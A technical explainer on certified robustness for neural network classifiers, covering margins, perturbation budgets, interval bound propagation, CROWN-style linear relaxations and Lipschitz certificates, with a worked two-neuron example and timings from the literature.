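# Certified robustness bounds: proving that a model's decision survives bounded input changes, and why the bounds are conservative

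## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine learning model's decision on one input stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it, including inputs nobody has tried. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, and it grew out of a weakness researchers have known about in those networks for more than a decade.

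An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, without moving any pixel value by more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Their explanation starts with a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $w$. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon w n$, so when $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands, changes too small to see add up to a large shift. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can do well on noisy images and still fail on a deliberately altered one. Later models are also vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering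 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled commercial models that answer questions about images, using long-known methods and image changes computed on other, public models.

Many defences that seemed robust were later broken by stronger attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out that with such a defence, we can say only that a specific attack failed to change a prediction. A certificate establishes that no input change up to a set limit will change the prediction, regardless of the attack used.

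### Margin, budget and perturbation set

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and its decision is the class with the highest logit. The margin measures how far that class leads. Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for the class the model chooses there, and $z_j(x')$ for the logit of class $j$ at some other input $x'$. The margin at $x'$ is

$$m(x') = z_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x').$$

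With logits of 7.1 for "cat", 4.6 for "dog" and 1.0 for "ship", the decision is "cat" and the margin is 2.5. The class $y$ stays fixed while $x'$ varies, so a negative margin at $x'$ means that another class has a higher logit there. The decision holds while the margin is positive, and a margin of zero counts as a failure in a conservative proof.

A budget is the limit on how much an input may change, and the perturbation set contains every input within that limit of the original. Three measures of change are common for images.

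An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each coordinate (one pixel, in a greyscale image) but lets all of them change at once. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) applies this budget to MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each of the 784 pixel values can move by up to 0.1, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the extremes of brightness.

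An $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Cohen and colleagues note that an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 pixels.

An $\ell_0$ budget limits how many coordinates change but does not limit how far each one moves within its valid range. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies budgets of this type, in which an attacker may change, for example, any five pixels of an image. A 28×28 image contains about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels, and the new values within each set range over a continuum.

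A certificate for one kind of budget may be of little use against another. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 8 steps out of 255 is a modest $\ell_\infty$ change, but its Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length is about 1.7, so a certificate for an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 does not cover it.

### Certification as a worst-case problem

The movement caused by a change is the fall in the margin, $d(x') = m(x) - m(x')$. The achievable movement $D^*$ is the largest fall anywhere in the perturbation set:

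$$D^* = \max_{x' \text{ within budget}} \; \big( m(x) - m(x') \big).$$

The decision is stable exactly when $D^* < m(x)$. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), gives an equivalent formulation. It finds the smallest lead of the chosen class over each rival class separately, and the decision is stable if every minimum is positive.

Finding $D^*$ itself is hard for a network of any size. A proof can do without it, provided that some number $U$ is known to be at least as large as $D^*$. If $U < m(x)$, then for every $x'$ in the perturbation set

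$$m(x') = m(x) - d(x') \;\ge\; m(x) - D^* \;\ge\; m(x) - U \;>\; 0,$$

and no allowed change can alter the decision. Most certificates have this form. Verifiers, the programs that produce them, often get $U$ by solving an easier problem (a relaxation) whose worst case is at least as bad as the real one. The argument runs in one direction only. When $U$ comes out above the starting margin, the decision may be unstable, or $U$ may simply be too large.

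### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The logit of class A is always 2.5, and the logit of class B is $h_1 + h_2$. At the input $(0, 0)$ both neurons are at zero and class A wins. Its margin at any point is

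$$m(x_1, x_2) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Let each coordinate change by at most 1, so that the perturbation set is the square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The margin starts at 2.5, and the movement at a point is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Four cases cover the whole square:

- If $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both at least zero, the movement is their sum, $2x_1$. Since $x_1 \le 1$, it is at most 2.
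- If only $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, the movement is $x_1 + x_2$, and two coordinates of at most 1 each cannot add up to more than 2.
- If only $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, the movement is $x_1 - x_2$, again at most 2.
- If neither is positive, the margin does not move.

So no point of the square gives a movement above 2, and every point on the edge $x_1 = 1$, such as $(1, 0)$, gives exactly 2. The lowest margin in the square is therefore 0.5, and the decision is stable. If the limit is $\epsilon$ instead of 1, the largest movement is $2\epsilon$, so the decision holds for every $\epsilon$ below 1.25.

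Neuron $h_1$ can reach 2 at the corner $(1, 1)$, and $h_2$ can reach 2 at the corner $(1, -1)$. They cannot both reach 2 at the same input, because each is zero at the corner where the other reaches 2. A method that bounds each neuron separately is liable to miss this.

### Bounds from two sides

The case analysis was short because two neurons have only four combinations of on and off. A network with a thousand neurons has up to $2^{1000}$, so for most networks $D^*$ stays unknown, and researchers bound it from below and above.

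The lower bound comes from attacks, which search for an allowed change that alters the decision. Every input an attack tries has a movement that is, by definition, no larger than $D^*$, so the largest movement found so far, $L$, is a lower bound on $D^*$. In the example network, an attack that tries $(0.5, 0.5)$ finds a movement of 1. If it then tries $(1, 0)$, it finds a movement of 2, which is the maximum, but the search doesn't prove that. Many attacks rank candidate changes by predicted effect to decide which to try next. This ranking can make the search much faster, but it doesn't limit the effect of the untried changes.

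The upper bound comes from a verifier, and together they give

$$L \;\le\; D^* \;\le\; U.$$

Raghunathan and colleagues wrote out a longer version of this chain. It starts with the result of any particular attack, followed by that of the best possible attack. A series of upper bounds comes next, each at least as large as the one before, ending with one that a computer can calculate efficiently.

For a given input, comparing $L$ and $U$ with the starting margin $m(x)$ has three possible outcomes. If $U < m(x)$, the decision is certified. If $L \ge m(x)$, the attack has broken it (counting a tie as a failure). If $L < m(x) \le U$, the case is undecided because both the attack and the proof failed.

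Some undecided inputs are stable. The slack of a certificate method at an input is $U - D^*$, the amount by which the bound overshoots. Subtracting $D^*$ from both sides of $U < m(x)$ shows that the method certifies a stable decision exactly when its slack is smaller than $m(x) - D^*$, the margin left over in the worst case. In the example, this remaining margin is 0.5. A bound of 2.2 has a slack of 0.2, so it certifies the decision. A bound of 3 has a slack of 1, so it leaves the input undecided even though the decision is stable.

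*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rules for the annual competition for neural network verifiers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof that a property holds or for a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. When tools disagree, the burden of proof lies on the one that reports a violation. This is sensible because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while no such quick check exists for a claim about infinitely many inputs.

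### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a decision that an allowed change can alter. It is complete if, given enough time, it can either prove that any given decision is stable or find a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every input is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that certifies a useful share of the stable decisions.

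Verifiers that rely on an upper bound $U$ are sound as long as $U$ is an upper bound. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain this by classifying inputs by the four outcomes of a diagnostic test. A false positive is an input that is certified even though an allowed change alters the decision, which soundness rules out by construction. False negatives, stable inputs that the verifier fails to certify, generally do occur. Nobody can count them directly, because an incomplete verifier gives the same answer for them as for unstable inputs.

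The verifier of Deng and colleagues is complete. It splits the possible sets of changed pixels into groups, tries to prove each group safe with a bound, and subdivides the groups where the bound fails. Any individual sets that remain are small enough for an exact solver, which either proves the set safe or returns an altered image. The soundness and completeness theorems both assume that the exact solver has these properties itself. Completeness also depends on having enough time. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, a complete verifier that hits its time limit leaves the input undecided.

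A decision's stability is a separate question from whether anyone can prove it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, gives two examples. A network trained on heavily varied data may be hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the point where the decision flips, but the certificates are of little use if those distances are tiny.

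### From single decisions to accuracy figures

Papers usually report results as shares of a test set at a fixed budget. Three such shares matter here, and all of them count only inputs that the model classifies correctly to begin with. Certified accuracy is the share that is correct and certified. True robust accuracy is the share that is correct and stable, whether or not anyone can prove it. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that is correct and that a given set of attacks failed to change. For the same test inputs and the same budget,

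$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

The first inequality follows from soundness, since every certified input is stable. The second holds because no attack that keeps to the budget can change a stable decision, so every correct and stable input survives and counts towards the empirical figure. An unsound verifier would break the first inequality, and an attack that oversteps the budget would break the second. (The names vary between papers. Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier certifies, which is the opposite end of the chain.)

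Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Its certified accuracy was therefore at least 65%. Unless the network is also tested with attacks, the only upper bound on its accuracy under attack is its ordinary accuracy of 95.8%, so the true value could be anywhere from 65% to 95.8%.

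Each end of the range also depends on the tools used. For one MNIST network, Maleki and Adibi report a certified accuracy of 22% with a single, relatively tight verifier and 36% after they ran a less compute-intensive one first, against a ceiling of 48%. The tighter verifier had failed to finish its calculation on some inputs that the other could handle. At the upper end, a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. To address this, *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, runs the same collection of attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry and invites outside attacks tailored to particular models. Adding an attack can only lower the empirical figure or leave it unchanged.

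### A certified decision can be wrong

A deployed model receives inputs that someone may already have altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the standard way to use certificates in that setting, which is to run the verifier on each input, act on the decision if it is certified, and abstain otherwise. This works because distance is symmetric. If the received input lies within the budget of some clean original, the original also lies within the budget of the received input, so a certificate for the received input guarantees that the model gives both the same label.

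Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking predictions against the test set's labels, but a deployed model has no labels to check against.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can produce these cases on purpose. Their method ignores the budget and searches for large but smooth changes, mostly gradual shifts in brightness, that a viewer hardly notices. It alters the image until the classifier gives the same wrong label to it and to the inputs around it. The certified radius is the largest budget for which the certification method proves the decision stable. In one instance the classifier mislabelled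 the altered photograph with a certified radius of 0.24, while the original had a radius of only 0.13. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones in all four configurations tested. The result was weaker on the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the average radii were about equal in one configuration and clearly smaller for the altered images in two others. All of these certificates were true, but they did not cover the original images, which were further from the altered ones than the budget allowed.

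A certificate can mislead if its budget is so large that the correct answer changes within it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. They altered digits within that budget to try to make people read them as different digits. The model agreed with human labellers on only 12% of the examples altered by hand and 60% of those altered by an automated procedure. It kept its original answer, as the certificate guaranteed, but that answer was no longer right. These are deliberately chosen worst cases, and a budget of 0.4 is nearly half the full brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand changes that large. They expect the same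 conflict on harder tasks once models for those tasks are comparably robust.

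## Proofs that bound every layer: intervals and linear relaxations

A verifier can obtain the upper bound $U$ on movement by working out which values each neuron could take on any input in the perturbation set. It does this one layer at a time, because the range of a single weighted sum or ReLU is easy to calculate. The methods below differ mainly in how well they track the relationships between neurons' values. In the two-neuron example, where the achievable movement is 2, the crudest method gives a bound of 4 and the others give 3.

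### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) expresses the calculation in terms of interval centres and radii.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the perturbation set is a box, with the original input at its centre and a radius of $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If the inputs of the layer lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ (one entry per coordinate), its outputs lie in a box with centre and radius

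$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. For the radius, write an input as the centre plus a deviation $\delta$. Output $i$ then deviates from its own centre by $\sum_j W_{ij}\delta_j$. This sum is largest when every $\delta_j$ has its full size $r_j$ and the same sign as the weight $W_{ij}$, and it then equals $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j$. The limits for each output are $l = \mu' - r'$ and $u = \mu' + r'$.

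A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest output comes from its smallest input and its largest output from its largest input:

$$[\,l,\; u\,] \;\longrightarrow\; [\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l),\; \mathrm{ReLU}(u)\,].$$

The same rule works for any other increasing function that a network applies to each neuron separately, such as the sigmoid.

The final box contains every output that the network can produce from the perturbation set. Every allowed input lies in the first box by definition. If the values it produces at one layer lie in that layer's box, the values at the next layer must lie in the next box, because the formulas give the extremes over the whole of the current box. The same reasoning applies at each layer up to the output. The final box usually also contains outputs that no allowed input produces.

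In the example network, the two ReLUs have inputs $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. For the rest of this section, $z$ denotes a ReLU input rather than a logit. The perturbation set has centre $(0, 0)$ and radius 1 in both coordinates. The weights in both sums have absolute value 1, so each sum has centre 0 and radius 2, which gives the interval $[-2, 2]$. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0, 2]$. The logit of class B is their sum, so it lies in $[0, 4]$, while the logit of class A stays at 2.5. The bound on movement is 4, which exceeds the starting margin of 2.5, so certification fails.

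Each neuron can reach 2, but never both at the same input, and the interval calculation adds the two maxima anyway. Intervals lose precision even without the ReLUs, as in an example from *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) that uses the same two sums. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ to $x_1 - x_2$ gives $2x_1$, which lies between $-2$ and 2. Interval arithmetic gives a range from $-4$ to 4, twice the true width, because separate ranges for the two sums don't record that $x_2$ enters them with opposite signs.

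### Straight lines around a ReLU

A verifier can use such cancellations by bounding each neuron with a linear formula in the inputs instead of a number. Linear layers then lose no precision, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is also a linear formula. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, which are not linear.

Suppose a verifier has already shown that the input $z$ of a certain ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. If $u \le 0$, it always returns zero. Either way it behaves as a linear function on the whole perturbation set, and the verifier can use that function exactly. Only a neuron whose input can take either sign ($l < 0 < u$), which the literature calls unstable, needs an approximation. The usual one, the triangle relaxation, allows the output $h$ to be any number that satisfies

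$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The first two conditions hold for every ReLU. The third describes a straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, equaling 0 at $z = l$ and $u$ at $z = u$. The ReLU is flat and then rises, so it lies below this line between the ends. Together the conditions enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU itself forms the two lower sides, but the linear conditions also allow every other point in the triangle.

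No straight line gives a tighter upper bound over the whole range, because any such line must be at least 0 at $z = l$ and at least $u$ at $z = u$. The line overshoots most at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0 and the line's value is $-ul/(u - l)$. This overshoot is 1 for a range of $[-2, 2]$ and 0.5 for $[-1, 1]$. Narrower ranges inside the network therefore give tighter bounds at its output.

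*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits the triangle to Ehlers (2017). It also shows that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, which limits how tight any method that relaxes neurons one at a time can be.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the largest movement into a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The solution is an upper bound on the achievable movement, because every value the real network can take also satisfies the relaxed conditions.

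### Backward substitution

Solving linear programs for a whole network is slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which gets a valid bound without a solver. CROWN keeps one upper and one lower line for each unstable neuron. The upper line is the one from the triangle, and the lower line is $h \ge \alpha z$, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

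The calculation starts at the output. The movement against one rival class is, up to a constant, a weighted sum $\sum_i c_i h_i$ over the last hidden layer. Where $c_i$ is positive, CROWN replaces $h_i$ by its upper line. Where $c_i$ is negative, it uses the lower line, since a negative term is largest when $h_i$ is smallest. Each replacement can only raise the expression, so the result is still an upper bound. It is now a linear formula in the ReLU inputs $z_i$, each of which is a weighted sum over the layer before. CROWN inserts those sums, collects the terms that belong to the same neuron, and repeats the procedure one layer further back until only the input coordinates remain:

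$$d(x') \;\le\; a^\top x' + k \qquad \text{for every } x' \text{ within the budget.}$$

The maximum of a linear formula over the perturbation set can be computed directly, without a search. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ around the original input $x$, the maximum is $a^\top x + k + \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the Euclidean length of $a$ replaces the sum of absolute values.

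In the example, each ReLU input lies in $[-2, 2]$, so the upper line is $2(z + 2)/4$, or $(z + 2)/2$. The movement is $h_1 + h_2$, and both coefficients are positive, so CROWN uses two upper lines:

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + 2}{2} + \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so certification fails again. The remaining slack of 1 comes entirely from the two lines. At $(1, 0)$, both ReLU inputs and both true outputs are 1, but each line gives 1.5.

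The same network passes with a smaller perturbation set. If the budget is an $\ell_2$ distance of 1, the allowed inputs form a disc inside the square, and each ReLU input lies between $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$. These narrower ranges change the upper line to $(z + \sqrt{2})/2$ and the bound to $x_1 + \sqrt{2}$, which is at most about 2.41 and therefore below the margin. The achievable movement is still 2, because the disc also contains the point $(1, 0)$.

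#### Limits for the neurons in between

The lines for a neuron depend on its limits $l$ and $u$, so a verifier must compute those limits before it can start the substitution from the output. CROWN computes them with the same procedure, layer by layer from the first hidden layer up, treating each hidden neuron as an output and working backwards from it to the input.

A deeper version of the example shows why it doesn't just take these limits from intervals. This version adds a third hidden neuron with input $t = h_1 + h_2 - 1$, and the logit of class B is $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. The achievable movement is now 1. Intervals give $t$ a range of $[-1, 3]$ and bound the movement by 3, so they fail. Backward substitution gives $t \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$. With a range of $[-1, 2]$, the new neuron's upper line is $2(t + 1)/3$, and substituting $t \le x_1 + 1$ gives a bound of 2. If a verifier keeps the interval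 range for $t$ and uses substitution only for the final step, the line is $3(t + 1)/4$ and the bound is 2.25.

Both of these results would certify the decision, but in larger networks the difference between them can determine whether the proof succeeds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split CROWN's calculations between two graphics processors, and one of their designs used intervals for some of the hidden neurons to avoid sending data back and forth. They tested it on standard MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, where each pixel could change by up to 0.02. At depth two, the output limits matched ordinary CROWN's to within rounding error. At depth four they were off by up to 5.6, and at depth six by up to 792. All of the limits were still sound, but those that were off by hundreds would not help prove a margin of a few units.

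#### One bound for the margin

A verifier could bound each logit separately, then subtract the rival's upper bound from the chosen class's lower bound. This gives a valid lower bound on the margin between them, but it can be loose. Suppose the chosen class has the logit $h + 1$ and its rival has the logit $h$, where $h$ lies in $[0, 2]$. The margin is always 1. Separate bounds put the first logit at 1 or more and the second at 2 or less, which proves only that the margin is at least $-1$. This bound is loose because it combines the first logit's value at $h = 0$ with the second's value at $h = 2$, and no single input produces both.

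The margin over one rival is a weighted sum over the last hidden layer, where each weight is the difference between the two classes' weights. A verifier can therefore treat the margin as the output and bound it directly, so that anything the two logits share cancels before any approximation. With intervals, a neuron with weight $w$ for the chosen class and $w'$ for the rival then adds $|w - w'|$ times its radius to the uncertainty. This is never more than the $|w| + |w'|$ times its radius that it would add if the logits were bounded separately. With ten classes, the verifier bounds nine margins and uses the smallest lower bound.

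Gowal and colleagues found that this step gave a small but consistent improvement when they trained networks with interval bounds, especially for small networks. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for CROWN, where it has a second advantage. It bounds the margin with a single linear formula instead of bounding two logits with separate formulas, which may reach their extremes at different inputs. The step changes nothing in the example network because the logit of class A is constant.

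### Tuning the free slopes

The bound is sound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the lower line. If $z$ is positive, $\alpha z$ is at most $z$, which is the true output of the ReLU. If $z$ is negative, $\alpha z$ is zero or less, and the true output is zero. The line therefore never rises above the ReLU, and the substitution gives a valid upper bound on movement for every combination of slopes across the network, although a poor choice of slopes makes the bound looser.

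CROWN sets the slope of each lower line to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's rule raised the average $\ell_\infty$ distance they could certify by 21% for a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

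A small area is not always what matters, though. Change the example so that the logit of class B is $h_1 - h_2$. The starting margin is still 2.5 and the achievable movement is still 2, at the corner $(1, 1)$. Now $h_2$ has a negative coefficient, so its lower line enters the bound:

$$h_1 - h_2 \;\le\; \frac{z_1 + 2}{2} - \alpha z_2 \;=\; 1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha\right) x_1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha\right) x_2.$$

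Over the square, the right-hand side is at most $1 + |\tfrac{1}{2} - \alpha| + |\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha|$. CROWN's rule sets $\alpha = 1$ here, which gives a bound of 3, too large to certify the decision. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 gives a bound of 2, which is exact.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now known as alpha-CROWN, which searches for good slopes automatically. It chooses initial slopes by a simple rule, calculates the bound, and uses the bound's gradient to adjust each slope. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the method resets it to the nearest end. In the modified example, the bound is $1 + 2\alpha$ for slopes above 0.5, so the search lowers the slope from 1 until the bound reaches 2. The search may miss the best slopes in a large network, but it can stop at any step and still return a valid bound.

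If the limits of the hidden neurons are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the full linear program built on those limits. Xu and colleagues found that alpha-CROWN can do better, because the limits themselves depend on the slopes of earlier layers. Adjusting those slopes narrows the ranges in the middle of the network and so shrinks the triangles in later layers, whereas a linear program takes the triangles as given. In the case they plot, the tuned bound soon became tighter than the one from the original linear program. A new linear program built with the improved limits then gave a slightly tighter bound than the tuned one.

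Tuning leaves the original example's bound at 3. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients in the expression for its movement, so the bound doesn't use the lower lines. The full linear program also gives 3.

Intervals are sometimes tighter than backward substitution. In the modified example, intervals give $h_1 \le 2$ and $h_2 \ge 0$, and so the exact bound of 2, while CROWN with its standard rule gives 3. Intervals lose the links between neurons but treat each ReLU exactly, whereas substitution keeps the links but approximates the ReLUs. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, observed that intervals tend to be tighter in networks with few layers or very narrow layers. They computed both bounds at every neuron and kept the tighter one, which is sound because both bounds are valid.

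### What the bounds cost

Running a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons on one input takes about $mn^2$ multiplications. Interval propagation takes about twice as many. A backward substitution from one neuron also takes up to about $mn^2$ steps, but CROWN does one for each of the $mn$ neurons, so the total is on the order of $m^2n^3$. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this is on the order of $10^7$ steps for intervals and $10^{11}$ for CROWN.

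| Method | Order of the work | Bound on movement in the example | Certifies the example for budgets below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $mn^2$ | 4 | 0.625 |
| Backward substitution (CROWN) | $m^2n^3$ | 3 | 0.83 |
| Tuned slopes (alpha-CROWN) | $m^2n^3$ for each adjustment | 3 | 0.83 |
| Full linear program | two linear programs per hidden neuron | 3 | 0.83 |

The example is in fact stable for every budget below 1.25, so even the better methods certify only two thirds of that range.

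Timings from the papers show the same order. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, each pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds without bounds and 3.5 seconds with interval bounds. A method based on linear relaxations took 2 minutes. On a single processor thread, CROWN took about 3.6 seconds per image for the four-layer MNIST network and just under 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. Graphics processors have since made this much faster, because backward substitution consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications. Xu and colleagues report that computing their tuned bounds is roughly 10 to 100 times faster than using a linear program solver.

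The full linear program takes the most computation because it has to find the tightest limits for every hidden neuron before bounding the margin. Salman and colleagues ran it on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. Even with that much computation, they could search for the largest certifiable budget on only ten images from each of two datasets.

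Memory has also become a limit. Alpha-CROWN stores a slope for each unstable neuron and for each quantity it bounds, and verifiers that split a problem into cases need a separate set of slopes for each case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that, for an MNIST network with about 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when thousands of cases were in progress at once.

### Where the methods came from and what uses them

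Two groups published, at about the same time, the first certificates that were fast enough to compute during training. One group, Raghunathan and colleagues, used a semidefinite relaxation, which constrains the neurons jointly. The relaxation depends on the network's weights and not on the input, so it needs solving only once per pair of classes. Their version covered only networks with one hidden layer.

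Kolter and Wong started from the triangle relaxation and handled deeper networks. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid bound on the original. Kolter and Wong could therefore compute a dual solution with a formula instead of running a solver. Fast-Lin and CROWN, which followed later in 2018, replace the ReLUs with lines directly. Salman and colleagues then proved that all three methods do the same calculation and differ only in the slope of the lower line.

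By late 2018, the trend was towards tighter relaxations that required more computation. Gowal and colleagues instead used plain intervals, and obtained better certified results by training networks to suit those intervals.

CROWN and its successors are now part of general-purpose software. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended backward substitution from simple chains of layers to any network that a program can express as a graph of elementary operations, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. They also released an open-source library that does this. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, builds on that library and adds the method from *Beta-CROWN* (2021) for splitting neurons into cases. The bounds often suffice without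 splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that alpha-CROWN alone proved a property of a large image classifier, with about 95 megabytes of weights, for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

The same bounds can prove properties unrelated to classification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check neural networks that steer physical systems. One way to prove that such a system settles at its target is to find a function of its state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. The verifier bounds the change in this function over one step instead of the margin, and must show that the change is negative throughout a region of states. Where the first bound is too loose, the verifier divides the region and computes new bounds for the parts, tens of thousands at a time.

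*TorchLean*, a framework by George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), implements interval and CROWN-style bounds in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It can also check a certificate from an outside verifier against a formal definition of the network, so users do not have to trust the verifier's code.

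## Proofs from a bound on the network's sensitivity

Interval and linear bounds require propagating the perturbation set through the network again for every input. Proofs based on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the logits can change per unit of change in the input, take less computation. Once a verifier has an upper bound on this constant, certifying a decision takes one ordinary run of the model and a division.

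### The certificate

Let $z(x)$ be the vector of all logits at $x$, and suppose that for every pair of inputs

$$\|z(x') - z(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

The smallest $L$ that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is also valid. The decision at $x$ then holds for every $x'$ with

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \;<\; \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave a proof, which comes down to a few lines. Write $\delta_j$ for the change in logit $j$ between $x$ and $x'$. The lead of the chosen class $y$ over a rival $j$ falls by $\delta_j - \delta_y$. If two numbers have squares that add up to $s^2$, they differ by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so

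$$\delta_j - \delta_y \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\delta_j^2 + \delta_y^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|z(x') - z(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

This is true for every rival, so under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ the movement is at most $U = \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$, and the decision is stable if $U < m(x)$. The argument also works for other distance measures, with a suitable constant. Brau and colleagues mention a version that counts edits to a text.

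The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the whole change goes into lowering one logit and raising another by the same amount. As with interval bounds, a verifier can often get a tighter bound by bounding the lead directly. If the last layer computes logit $j$ with the weight vector $w_j$, and the layers before it together have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L'$, then the lead over class $j$ falls by at most $L'\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2\,\epsilon$. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this second bound in their experiments.

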